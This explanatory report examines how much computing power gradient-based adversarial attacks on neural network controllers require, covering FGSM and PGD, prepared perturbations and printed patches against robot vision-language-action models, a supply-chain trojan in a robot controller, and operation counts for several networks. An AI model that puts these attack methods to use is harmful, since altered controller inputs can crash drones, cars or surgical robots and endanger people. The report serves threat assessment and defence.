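# How much computing power it takes to attack a neural network controller, and what that means for threat models

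## Neural controllers and gradient-based attacks

A neural controller is a neural network whose output is, or directly sets, the command sent to a physical system. It may hold a drone at a given height, keep a car in its lane or guide a robot arm towards a cup. Like other neural networks, it can produce a badly wrong output when its input is changed in a small, calculated way. Attackers usually find such a change with a gradient-based attack. They choose a loss (a number that measures how bad the output is), differentiate it with respect to the input, and use the derivative to decide which way to change each part of the input.

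Training a neural network also relies on derivatives, and people train large ones on graphics processors. Whether an attacker needs a graphics processor too matters to the engineers who rate threats to vehicles, aircraft and robots. Far more people own a laptop than have access to specialised hardware, and the number of people able to mount an attack affects how seriously to take it.

### The feedback loop

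A neural network controller works in a loop. A sensor measures something about the machine, such as its height or speed, and the network turns the measurement into a command. An actuator (a motor, a valve, a steering column) carries out the command. The machine or process under control, called the plant, responds, and the sensor measures it again. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) defines a feedforward neural controller as a function from plant outputs to plant inputs. Such a controller keeps no memory of earlier readings, but recurrent networks, which do, can also serve as controllers. The whole arrangement has no settled name. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists "neural network control systems" and "neural feedback loops" among the terms in use.

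Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one turn of the loop as an equation. With the symbols slightly changed, it reads:

x_next = x + h · (F(x) + B · u(x) + e)

Here x is the state of the plant, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities. F(x) is the rate at which the state would change with no command, u(x) is the network's command, B converts that command into an effect on the state, and e is an outside disturbance such as wind. The time step h corresponds to the control period, the time between one command and the next. If a controller issues 50 commands a second, its control period is 20 milliseconds, and an attacker who wants a new input change for every reading has 20 milliseconds to compute each one.

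Neural controllers vary enormously in size, mostly because their inputs differ. The smallest take a handful of state variables, such as distances, speeds and angles, and output one or two commands.

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, take camera images instead. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked an early research example, a network that played video games. Its input for each decision was the last four frames of the game at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A lane-keeping network fed by a camera has the same general design, though its images show a road rather than a game screen.

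Vision-language-action models are far larger. They take camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "put the block in the bowl", and output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) describes the common architecture: a visual encoder turns the images into features, a large language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the commands. OpenVLA, a widely known open model of this type, has 7 billion parameters. Some of these models generate a command piece by piece, as a chatbot generates words, which is slow. Others output a sequence of future actions from a single observation, so the network runs less often than the robot moves. Computing a gradient takes a small multiple of the compute needed to run the network once, so attacking a larger model takes correspondingly more compute.

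### The attack as a maximisation problem

Write x for the input that the controller should receive and δ for the change that the attacker adds to it. The attacker may alter each number in the input by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The problem is then:

maximise L(x + δ) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The loss L represents the attacker's goal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem its standard form and made it part of training robust networks. The defender looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the attacker has made it as large as the budget allows. In work on images, the budget usually represents the changes a person wouldn't notice. For a controller, it is more sensible to set the budget at the largest error that the system's own plausibility checks would let through. That limit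 depends on the sensor.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, gives a quick approximate answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x))

The gradient ∇ₓL(x) lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each input. The method uses only the sign of each derivative, raising the input by ε if the derivative is positive and lowering it by ε if the derivative is negative. Computing the formula takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

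Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller stride α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

The projection Π moves any input that is more than ε from its original value back to within that limit. According to Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, PGD usually takes tens to hundreds of forward and backward passes, while FGSM takes one of each. The extra steps help because the gradient of a real network changes as the input moves, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway along. In the image experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and runs from 100,000 random starting points ended at very similar values.

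### One step by hand

Take a drone whose controller reads two numbers in scaled units: x₁, how far the drone is below its target height, and x₂, how fast it is climbing. The controller is linear, which makes it a neural network with no hidden layers, and its command sets the vertical acceleration:

u = 2.0 · x₁ − 1.5 · x₂

Suppose the drone is a little low and climbing slowly, with x = (0.10, 0.04). The command is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14, so the drone accelerates upwards, as it should.

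The attacker wants the drone to sink and chooses the loss L = −u. The derivative of L is −2.0 with respect to x₁ and +1.5 with respect to x₂, so the signs are −1 and +1. With a budget of ε = 0.05, FGSM subtracts 0.05 from the first input and adds 0.05 to the second. The controller now receives (0.05, 0.09) and outputs 0.100 − 0.135 = −0.035, so the drone accelerates downwards.

The command has moved by 0.175, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.05 × (2.0 + 1.5). No other change within the budget moves it further, because each input has already changed by the full 0.05 in the direction that lowers the command. Adding 0.05 to both inputs is a change of the same size in a different direction, and it raises the command by only 0.025. PGD does no better than FGSM here, because the gradient of a linear controller is the same everywhere. With a step size of 0.02, PGD would exceed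 the budget on the third step, and the projection would return it to the point FGSM had already reached.

The choice of loss matters even in this small case. The squared difference between the normal command and the altered one, which seems a natural measure of harm, has zero derivative at the unaltered input, so a single gradient step from there leaves the input unchanged. Starting from a random point inside the budget avoids the problem.

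The same arithmetic explains why networks with many inputs are fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts its output by ε · m · n, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs even though the budget for each input stays fixed. When they tested a linear model (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a budget of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is exact for linear models but approximate for deep networks, where it works to the extent that the network behaves almost linearly over short distances, as many common designs do.

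### From classifiers to controllers

Goodfellow's examples were classifiers. In 2017, Huang and colleagues applied FGSM to learned policies, which are networks trained by trial and error to choose actions. They tested it on four Atari games and three training algorithms. (Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with an earlier demonstration in the same year.) Huang and colleagues chose FGSM because it needs little computation, and accepted that it might succeed somewhat less often than slower methods. The choice was a convenience for exploratory research, not a claim about what hardware an attacker would have.

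In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. Rounding to ordinary 8-bit images erases a change that small, so an attacker would have to alter the values inside the computer, after the rounding.

One of the three algorithms, the deep Q-network, needed an adjustment. It estimates the value of each available action, meaning the total future reward to expect after taking it, and picks the action with the highest value. A tiny change in the input almost never changes which action it picks, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues got a usable gradient by converting the value estimates into smooth probabilities, which they used only to compute the attack.

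A controller's mistake changes the state of the plant, which determines the controller's next input, so one error can lead to another. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* lists this compounding of errors over many steps among the main differences between robot models and text-only ones, and *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) warns that an attacker can use the system's dynamics to turn small errors into catastrophic failures.

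Feedback also works against the attacker, and the drone shows both effects. If the attacker holds the same input change at every reading, the drone settles 0.0875 below its target height. There the controller reads a height error of 0.0375 and a climb rate of 0.05, the two terms cancel, and the command is zero. The lasting error is larger than the 0.05 change to each input, but it is bounded because the loop is stable and keeps correcting. A less stable plant might not recover at all. An attacker who reversed the signs in time with the drone's bobbing could increase the error to roughly 0.12 at the extremes, so constantly applying the change that does the most harm to a single command does not do the most harm to the flight.

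The attacker must therefore choose what to put into the loss, and published attacks differ on this. Some target a single action. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a patch, a printed pattern that steers a vision-language-action model towards an action of the attacker's choosing whenever it is in the robot's field of view. Others target a value estimate, as with the Q-network, or the machine's whole trajectory. The loss in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) rewards deviation from the normal path and failure of the task, as well as changes to individual actions. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) optimises a patch partly to make the robot's path more curved.

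Schott and colleagues distinguish losses that measure immediate divergence in the action from objectives that count reward over a whole episode. An attacker who targets long-term reward can plan ahead and exploit the dynamics, but usually needs much more preparation.

### What the attacker knows, and when the computing happens

An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access can only observe inputs and outputs, and commonly uses one of two methods. The first is to query the controller many times with slightly different inputs and infer from the outputs which changes do harm. The second is to train a surrogate model to stand in for the target network, compute the attack on the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Huang and colleagues found that such attacks often transferred, but less well when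 the attacker knew less about the target.

The hardware an attacker needs depends as much on when the computation happens as on what the attacker knows. Offline computation happens before the attack and can take as long as the attacker is willing to wait. Online computation happens during the attack and must finish within the control period. FGSM requires online computation at every step if it is applied afresh to each sensor reading. Schott and colleagues contrast such methods with adversarial policies, which are second networks that attackers train in advance to produce harmful input changes. Training an adversarial policy takes a lot of computation, but running it during the attack takes little.

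A universal perturbation is a single input change, computed in advance, that harms the controller's output on most inputs, so the attacker has almost nothing left to compute during the attack. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* applies this idea with a single patterned ball that an attacker places in the robot's workspace. Wang and colleagues compute a fixed patch from the opening moments of a task and leave it in place for the rest.

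An accelerator is a processor built for parallel arithmetic, usually a graphics processor. Computing a gradient consists largely of multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another, and an accelerator does thousands of these at once where an ordinary processor does a few. An ordinary processor can do the same calculations more slowly, provided the network fits in memory. Whether the extra time matters depends on the size of the network, the number of steps in the attack, and whether the attack has to be computed within the control period.

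### Threat models

A threat model sets out the goal, knowledge, access and resources of the attacker a defence has to withstand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and access. It has no separate heading for computing power, which would have to come under capabilities.

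*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on a network that directs simulated troops in the strategy game StarCraft II. No physical plant is involved, but the threat model has the same form as one for a drone. The attacker wants the network's side to receive a low reward, can intercept and modify observations before they reach the network, and has white-box access to its weights. Dabholkar and colleagues say that they assume white-box access so that the attacker can generate the changes efficiently, and they prefer FGSM to PGD because it takes less computation. Assuming that the attacker knows the weights partly replaces an assumption they might otherwise have to make about the attacker's hardware.

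Cryptographers promise security only against adversaries who cannot run impossibly long calculations. Mądry and colleagues compare their own restriction on attackers to this limit on computing power, but theirs confines the attacker to methods that use gradients and does not limit the number of operations.

Besides computing power, an attacker needs time, money, skill and a way to get the altered input into the control loop, such as placing an object in front of a camera or breaking into the link between sensor and network. These resources can partly replace one another, though computing power cannot replace access to the input. An attacker without an accelerator may be able to run an ordinary processor for a week before the attack, and one who has stolen the weights can skip the queries that a black-box attacker would have to make.

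## Three views of what limits the attacker

Anyone who rates the threat to a neural controller assumes, at least tacitly, that some resource limits the attacker. One view is that this resource is computing power. A second is that computing power hardly matters, because an ordinary processor is enough. A third is that attackers lack access and knowledge, and that those who have both can do harm without calculating anything. Only the third view has a position paper arguing for it, and that paper is about machine learning security in general. The other two mostly appear as a sentence of motivation, a line in a threat model or an entry in a scoring scheme, so stating either fairly requires drawing on several papers.

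### Computation as a barrier

The control period, T, is the deadline for an attack computed live. Let t be the time the attacker's machine needs to run the network once, c the cost of a gradient step as a multiple of t, and K the number of steps. The attack keeps up only if

c · K · t ≤ T

Designers choose a network that fits within T on the machine's own chip, but they have no reason to leave spare time for an attacker's computation. If running the network once takes up a large part of T, an attacker with similar hardware might have time for a single step but not for all the steps of PGD. To finish them all within T, the attacker needs a smaller t, which means a faster processor.

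Tekgul and Marchal (2021) state this argument most plainly in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They reject as unrealistic any attack that takes longer than the average gap between two observations. They add that some iterative attacks try several altered versions of the same moment on the victim and reset the environment after each, which nobody can do to a moving robot. A controller that uses several past frames is harder still to attack, because it may have stored clean copies of them before the attacker has worked out what to change. Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) steer robots by altering their camera images in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, and they also write that an attacker at run time typically cannot rely on iterative optimisation.

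The deadline is even tighter if the attack runs on the victim's own computer. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran their attacks inside the software of small research cars. There, PGD adds computation to the control loop, so each frame takes longer to process and the frame rate falls. The delay may itself do harm, since even modest delays can destabilise a feedback loop, but a monitoring system could also detect it.

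Large models strengthen the case. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes attacks on models that interpret images and text together, which are closely related to the vision-language-action models that control robots. The attacks reduce computation by calculating gradients only for the part of the model that encodes the image, but they were still run on a data-centre graphics processor, which few people own. This doesn't prove that an attacker would need the same hardware, and the reduction suggests that some of the computation was due to the attack method rather than the model.

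Defences may also increase the computation an attacker needs. *AdvScan* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks from a device's power consumption, compares FGSM and PGD with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The Carlini–Wagner attack can work better against defences but takes significantly more computation. On this reasoning, a manufacturer who hardened a controller against attacks that need little computation would leave attackers with more demanding methods.

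If all this is right, any rating of the effort an attack demands should include hardware. *RMF* (Schröder and Breier, 2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine learning models, lists the minimum hardware needed for an attack as a separate attribute, alongside attack time and the attacker's knowledge. Listing it separately implies that differences in hardware are worth recording, but Schröder and Breier do not argue that a lack of hardware stops anyone. Their framework also covers poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, and training a network takes far more computing power than altering one input. None of these papers contains the whole argument, from missed deadlines to a higher effort rating for attacks on a controller's inputs.

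### An ordinary processor is enough

The opposite view is that the inequality is correct but its terms are smaller than claimed. A controller must run on a chip inside the machine, where power, heat and memory are limited, so the network has to be small and t should be short on a laptop. The multiple c is small for any network. The attacker chooses K and can set it to 1 by using FGSM, the low-computation baseline in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study of attacks on four-legged robots.

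This part of the argument has exceptions. Some embedded chips, including those in Nguyen and colleagues' cars, contain a graphics processor, and a laptop without one isn't necessarily faster. The largest robot models may not run on the robot, and in that case its chip doesn't limit the size of the network.

The more powerful approach is to compute the perturbation beforehand, which removes T from the calculation. Tekgul and Marchal answer their own objection this way. Their attacker copies the victim's weights, records one episode of the victim at work, and can keep only the moments when the choice of action matters most. The attacker computes a universal perturbation from this record and later adds it to whatever the victim sees.

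A single fixed change can spoil a task but gives the attacker little control over what happens instead. Yin and colleagues address this by preparing a small set of patches, each pushing the robot in one direction: forward, backward, left or right. A human operator watches the robot and switches between patches from a keyboard to correct any drift. The attack can therefore respond to events without computing any gradients while it runs.

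*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a method between applying a fixed change and optimising the change live. The attacker trains a second network in advance, as with an adversarial policy, and this generator adapts the change to each camera image in one forward pass.

The strongest form of this view is that a slow processor only delays an attacker. Someone who can start early enough needs no special equipment, so a rating that already includes the time an attack takes would count the same obstacle twice if it also scored hardware separately.

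No author seems to defend this view outright for neural controllers. Nguyen and colleagues come closest. Their threat model requires that attackers be able to generate the attack on commodity hardware within the time limits of real-time operation. They assume this without arguing for it, and "commodity hardware" could include a consumer graphics card. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) offers weaker support. The researchers used a graphics processor for training but ran a copy of the trained policy on ordinary processors, and they describe their models as relatively small. However, they studied false traffic information that misleads drivers choosing a route, not the control of a vehicle.

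The papers that prepare attacks in advance don't settle the matter either. They show that an attacker can do the heavy computation outside the control period, but not that a laptop could do it. Yin and colleagues attack diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a sequence of actions through repeated refinement. To design one patch, they differentiate through the whole chain of refinements for many observations. This takes much more computation than one gradient for one sensor reading, and a patient attacker would want to know whether a laptop would need an hour or a year.

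### Access and knowledge as the limit

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue from economics that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so what matters is which attack needs the fewest. A machine learning model is only one component of a system, and attackers care about what the whole system does, so they will take the least demanding route to their goal. That route may not involve the model's mathematics at all. Apruzzese and colleagues also object to measuring the resources an attack needs by its queries or computation alone, because that leaves out human expertise.

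They support the argument with case studies of deployed systems and conclude that actual attackers use simple tactics. However, they say they cannot yet prove their central claim. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already observed that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from testing generative AI products at Microsoft, and one of their lessons is that breaking an AI system does not require computing gradients.

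elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, restate the argument for network intrusion detection systems, which inspect traffic for signs of an attack. Outsiders can neither read such a system's weights nor query it. The features of network traffic also constrain one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. elShehaby and Matrawy still give the attacker full access in their experiments, and call the assumption intentionally generous: a defence that holds up under it should do at least as well in practice. They regard blind changes, made with no knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack. Their earlier paper, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), takes Apruzzese and colleagues to have found no attacker who computed gradients for a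 real attack. Finding no such attacker is weaker than finding that none exists, since a successful attack of this kind might go unrecognised.

Findings about intrusion detection apply only partly to controllers. An attacker can buy a product that contains the controller and take it apart, and the weights of some robot models are public, so knowledge of the controller may be easier to get. Delivering the altered input may be harder, because a controller reads its own sensors, while an intrusion detector must examine traffic from strangers.

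For controllers, the argument is most persuasive when it focuses on where the attacker gains access. To alter individual pixels or state variables, an attacker generally has to write to the channel between the sensor and the network, and someone with that much access may have simpler targets within reach. Tekgul and Marchal concede that an attacker who can rewrite the victim's memory does not need to compute perturbations. Nguyen and colleagues include an attack that overrides steering commands after the network has produced them, which takes very little computation.

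An attacker can also compromise a controller before it is in use. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) describes an attacker who tampers with the supply chain and hides a small second network beside a robot's controller. The second network does nothing until the robot's position and goal match a chosen trigger, then alters the wheel speeds. This attacker needs access to the supply chain but doesn't have to optimise an attack while the robot is running.

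There are two good replies to the argument from access. The first is that an attacker may need to avoid detection. Tekgul and Marchal exclude crude substitutions, such as swapping one video frame for another, because a defender can easily detect them. In the telesurgery scenario of Jin and colleagues, a surgeon watches the same video stream that the attacker alters, so the attacker has a reason to prefer subtle changes. The second reply is that attackers have different degrees of access. A person who can leave a printed pattern where a robot will see it may have no access to the robot's software, and designing an effective pattern may well require gradients. The argument from access is therefore stronger against attackers who are already inside the robot's software than against those who can only change what the robot sees.

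Work on vision-language-action models also treats access to the model as the attacker's main difficulty. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) criticises earlier patch attacks for requiring all of the model's parameters and prior knowledge of its design and the robot arm. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) uses white-box access to find worst-case weaknesses but calls black-box attacks the more realistic threat to deployed systems. Neither paper concludes that gradients are useless to an attacker.

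Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, tested some of these assumptions by surveying AI practitioners. They found that researchers often assume attackers have more access and can make more queries than real systems allow. They also found that the conditions for all six types of attack they examined occur in practice, so an assumption that is generally too generous can still fit some systems. They want threat models to also include cost, which could include computation.

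### Where the views part

One view could be right for a drone controller with two inputs and another for a robot model with billions of parameters. Which view applies to a given system depends first on whether the attacker needs gradients at all, and then on four other questions.

The computation an attack needs grows with the size of the network, the number of gradient steps and, for a universal perturbation, the number of recorded observations. People who see computation as a barrier tend to have large models or many steps in mind, while those who think an ordinary processor is enough are thinking of small controllers. Counting the operations for each kind of network would give better evidence than listing the hardware that researchers happened to use.

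The argument that deadlines limit the attacker assumes that the attacker must compute changes to the input live. If a change prepared in advance does as much harm, the argument fails for networks of any size. Jin and colleagues compare a fixed change, live PGD and a trained generator, partly because a fixed change may not work on scenes missing from the data used to compute it. Whether deadlines limit the attacker depends mainly on how much less harm a prepared change does than a live one.

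Missing knowledge can also increase the computation an attack needs. The inequality above assumes that the attacker has the weights. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, defines black-box attacks on robot control as those that rely solely on queries, but *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who needs neither weights nor extra queries. This attacker starts from recordings of the task being done safely, trains a surrogate policy and a model of the safety constraints, and uses them to search for a new change at every control step. Working without the weights therefore adds computation both before and during the attack. If that is typical, access and computing power are not separate limits, because an attacker short of either will need more of the other.

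The remaining question is whether attacks that take little computing power reveal the worst damage. This matters to testers as much as to attackers, because a manufacturer might try FGSM on a controller, see the controller recover, and wrongly conclude that it is safe. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the effects of altered inputs compound. If only computationally demanding methods find the most harmful sequence of changes, a shortage of computing power could limit the damage from an attack without preventing the attack.

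A prior question is whether the attacker needs gradients at all. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients by arguing that an attacker could run much the same search with random changes, keeping the best at each step. The attacker could still exploit the weakness in the network, though the search would probably need more trials. An attacker who can write directly to the actuators needs no search, so the computing power needed for a gradient doesn't affect that threat. The four questions remain open for an attacker who can only change what the camera sees.

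## How many operations an attack takes

To use the inequality c · K · t ≤ T, we still need values for t, the time to run the network once, and c, the time a gradient step takes as a multiple of t. Anyone who knows the network's layer sizes and the processor's speed can estimate both on paper. The operation to count is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which Schott and colleagues call the most fundamental operation in attacks of this kind.

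### Four operations per weight

In a fully connected layer, every input feeds into every output. The layer multiplies its inputs x by a weight matrix A to get y = Ax, then applies a simple function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. A layer with 50 inputs and 50 outputs has 2,500 weights, so it needs about 5,000 floating-point operations (FLOPs), counting each multiplication and each addition as one.

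The backward pass works from the loss towards the input, one layer at a time. Each layer receives g, the derivative of the loss with respect to y, and has to produce the derivative with respect to x, which is Aᵀg. The transpose Aᵀ contains the same 2,500 numbers as A, so this product takes about 5,000 FLOPs too. Over all its layers, a network with W weights therefore needs about 2W FLOPs for the forward pass and another 2W for the backward pass:

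cost of K steps of PGD ≈ 4KW

A gradient step takes about twice as many operations as running the network, so c is about 2. Taking signs, projecting back into the budget and applying the ReLUs add a few operations per input or per neuron, which matters only for the smallest networks.

Measurements support the proportionality to K. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, timed attacks on a language model with 4 billion parameters, using an NVIDIA A100 data-centre graphics processor. The attacks processed 5.1 examples a second with one step, 2.6 with two, 1.0 with five and 0.5 with ten.

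Training needs a third product at each layer, gxᵀ, which gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. An attacker doesn't change the weights, so they can skip this product. *TrainDeeploy* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training networks on very small chips, counts operations the same way. Each matrix product in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, one for the inputs and one for the weights. The paper's test network, an image classifier with 280,000 parameters, takes 67 million FLOPs to run and 201 million for a full training step. An attack step on it would take about 134 million.

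That saving of a third is small compared with the difference in how many gradients are computed. Training computes gradients for thousands or millions of examples, usually many times over, whereas an attacker working on a single sensor reading computes K of them. People associate gradients with graphics processors mostly because training repeats the computation so many times.

### Convolutions and tokens

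The 4KW rule applies when the network uses each weight once per input. A convolutional network reuses its filters' weights at every position in the picture, so each layer's number of weights has to be multiplied by its number of positions. The operation count is then 4K times the sum of these products over all layers.

The Atari deep Q-network that DeepMind published in 2015 performs 9.3 million multiplications per decision, so a gradient step takes 37 million FLOPs. Multiplying its 1.7 million weights by four would have given only 7 million, because the convolutional layers use each weight many times. The first layer, for example, has only 8,192 weights but applies them at 400 positions, which makes 3.3 million multiplications. A later, fully connected layer has 1.6 million weights, about 95% of the network's total, but uses each once and so does only about 17% of the multiplications.

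Models built on transformers, the architecture behind chatbots, cut their input into tokens (patches of an image, pieces of words) and apply nearly every weight to every token. With n tokens, an attack takes about 4KWn operations. OpenVLA divides a camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, or 256 tokens, and the instruction and the robot's commands bring the total to roughly 300. The model also compares tokens with one another by multiplying pairs of numbers. Both numbers depend on the input, so the attacker saves no operations on this part relative to training, but with 300 tokens the comparisons add only one or two per cent to the total.

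OpenVLA normally generates its commands one token at a time, but an attacker can avoid that. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a study of the robustness of vision-language-action models, describes an attack on one such model that first records the command tokens the model outputs for the clean image, then searches for image changes that make those tokens less likely. Because the tokens are already known, a transformer can score them all in a single pass. This shortcut isn't available for diffusion policies, so their operation count has to be multiplied by the number of refinement passes.

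### The count for four networks

The table applies these rules to four networks of very different sizes. The figures are this report's own calculations from published layer sizes, not measurements, and they assume a processor that completes 20 billion FLOPs a second.

| Network | Weights | FLOPs per gradient step | Time for one step | Time for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advisory network | 13,000 | 52,000 | 3 microseconds | 26 microseconds |
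| Atari deep Q-network | 1.7 million | 37 million | 2 milliseconds | 19 milliseconds |
| ResNet-18, 224 × 224 pixel image | 11.7 million | 7 billion | 0.4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Vision-language-action model, 300 tokens | 7 billion | 8 trillion | 7 minutes | 70 minutes |

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and engineers have proposed compressing its large lookup tables into neural networks. The network researchers use most takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 neurons and scores five possible turn advisories. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) treats a network of this kind as a controller whose position readings an adversary can disturb. ResNet-18 is a standard image recognition network often used as the visual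 front end of a camera-based controller.

Some working controllers are smaller than any of these. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes policies that occupy between 536 bytes and 7.5 kilobytes on a 128 MHz microcontroller. At four bytes per weight, the largest has fewer than 2,000 weights, and a gradient step on it takes under 8,000 FLOPs.

Twenty billion FLOPs a second is a modest but plausible assumption for a laptop. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) timed control networks at DIII-D, a fusion experiment in the United States. One network, with 745,000 parameters, responded within 96 microseconds in 99% of cycles on a single core of a server processor. If its layers are fully connected, that is about 16 billion FLOPs a second. They also timed code made of plain loops, which took 1 to 2 nanoseconds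 per parameter, or between 1 and 2 billion FLOPs a second. A careless program can therefore run ten times slower than the table suggests. Well-tuned code on several cores can run much faster. Eight cores at 50 billion FLOPs a second each would cut the time for the largest model from seven minutes to 21 seconds.

### What the count leaves out

A processor also has to fetch the weights from memory. The ACAS Xu network's weights take up 52 kilobytes at 32 bits each and fit in the small, fast memory inside a processor core. A model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes even at 16 bits, more than many laptops have free, but a program can read the layers from disk as it needs them. At 3 gigabytes a second, reading the weights twice per step takes about ten seconds, which adds little to seven minutes of arithmetic. On a graphics processor that finishes the arithmetic in a fraction of a second,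 reading from disk at that speed would take up most of each step.

The backward pass also needs some intermediate results from the forward pass. For a network of ReLUs, an attacker needs to store one bit per neuron, recording whether the ReLU's input was positive. Training requires storing the values themselves, because the product gxᵀ contains x. With a transformer, both attacking and training require storing far more than one bit per neuron.

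A general-purpose framework such as PyTorch adds overhead to every operation, however small, because it has to check and dispatch each instruction. For the ACAS Xu network, this can easily take longer than the 3 microseconds of arithmetic. Frameworks may also compute the weight gradients unless the programmer turns them off, which raises the number of operations from 4W to 6W.

### Small networks on a graphics processor

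A graphics processor also adds a fixed delay. The main processor must copy the input over, launch a series of small programs called kernels, wait for them to finish and copy the result back. For a small network, this takes longer than the arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect by running the same networks on one processor core and on an A100. The smallest, with 3,000 parameters, responded within 3.6 microseconds on the core and 28 on the A100, again in 99% of cycles. The core was faster for every network up to 185,000 parameters. The 745,000-parameter network took about the same time on both, 96 microseconds on the core and 90 on the A100, and a convolutional network with 1.4 million parameters ran more than twice as fast on the A100. Structure also mattered. One network with 160,000 parameters took 216 microseconds on the A100 and 102 on the core because it consists of about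 a hundred small convolutions that run almost one after another.

Other papers report the same pattern. *Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control* (2026) reports that launching a kernel takes about 10 microseconds and that one pass through a small network takes at least 1 to 2 milliseconds. In *Learning Selective Merge Policies for Deadline-Constrained Coded Caching via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that schedules data transmissions took a median of 3.36 milliseconds on a GPU and 3.19 milliseconds on a CPU.

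The fixed overhead depends partly on how the code is written. *Faynt* (2026) describes networks that play a fighting game at 60 frames a second. With standard PyTorch code, they missed the 16.67-millisecond limit per frame on every graphics processor tested. Recording most of the kernels as a single unit to launch together and removing needless waits made the loop 5.4 to 9.2 times faster on two of the processors and brought it within the limit. The 10-million-parameter version also kept up on a laptop CPU, but the 75-million-parameter version was too slow on every CPU in the study.

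These timings are for forward passes, not gradients. A backward pass roughly doubles the arithmetic but also launches more kernels, so the network size at which a graphics processor becomes faster probably doesn't change much. Batching lowers that size. As Chen and colleagues point out, people train networks on many examples at once to keep thousands of cores busy, while a controller handles one input per cycle. An attacker who computes a new change for each sensor reading also handles one input at a time, and gains little from a graphics processor if the network is small. An attacker who prepares a universal perturbation from thousands of recorded observations can process them in batches, so a graphics processor helps even with a small network.

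### Gradients on microcontrollers

Several groups have run backpropagation on chips that cost a few dollars. They did it to let devices adapt to new data, but training includes nearly all the computation in an attack step, plus additional work.

*What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on such devices, describes backpropagation as feasible on common microcontrollers that have floating-point hardware and at least 256 kilobytes of memory, if the program uses memory sparingly. For example, Ellis (2026), a high-school robotics teacher, reports in *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* that training a convolutional network with 20,595 parameters took about nine minutes on a board that costs between $15 and $40. The network distinguishes three kinds of object in 64 by 64 pixel images and takes 159 milliseconds to classify one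 camera frame. By the rule above, a gradient step on the same board would take about a third of a second, compared with 0.14 milliseconds on the laptop assumed in the table.

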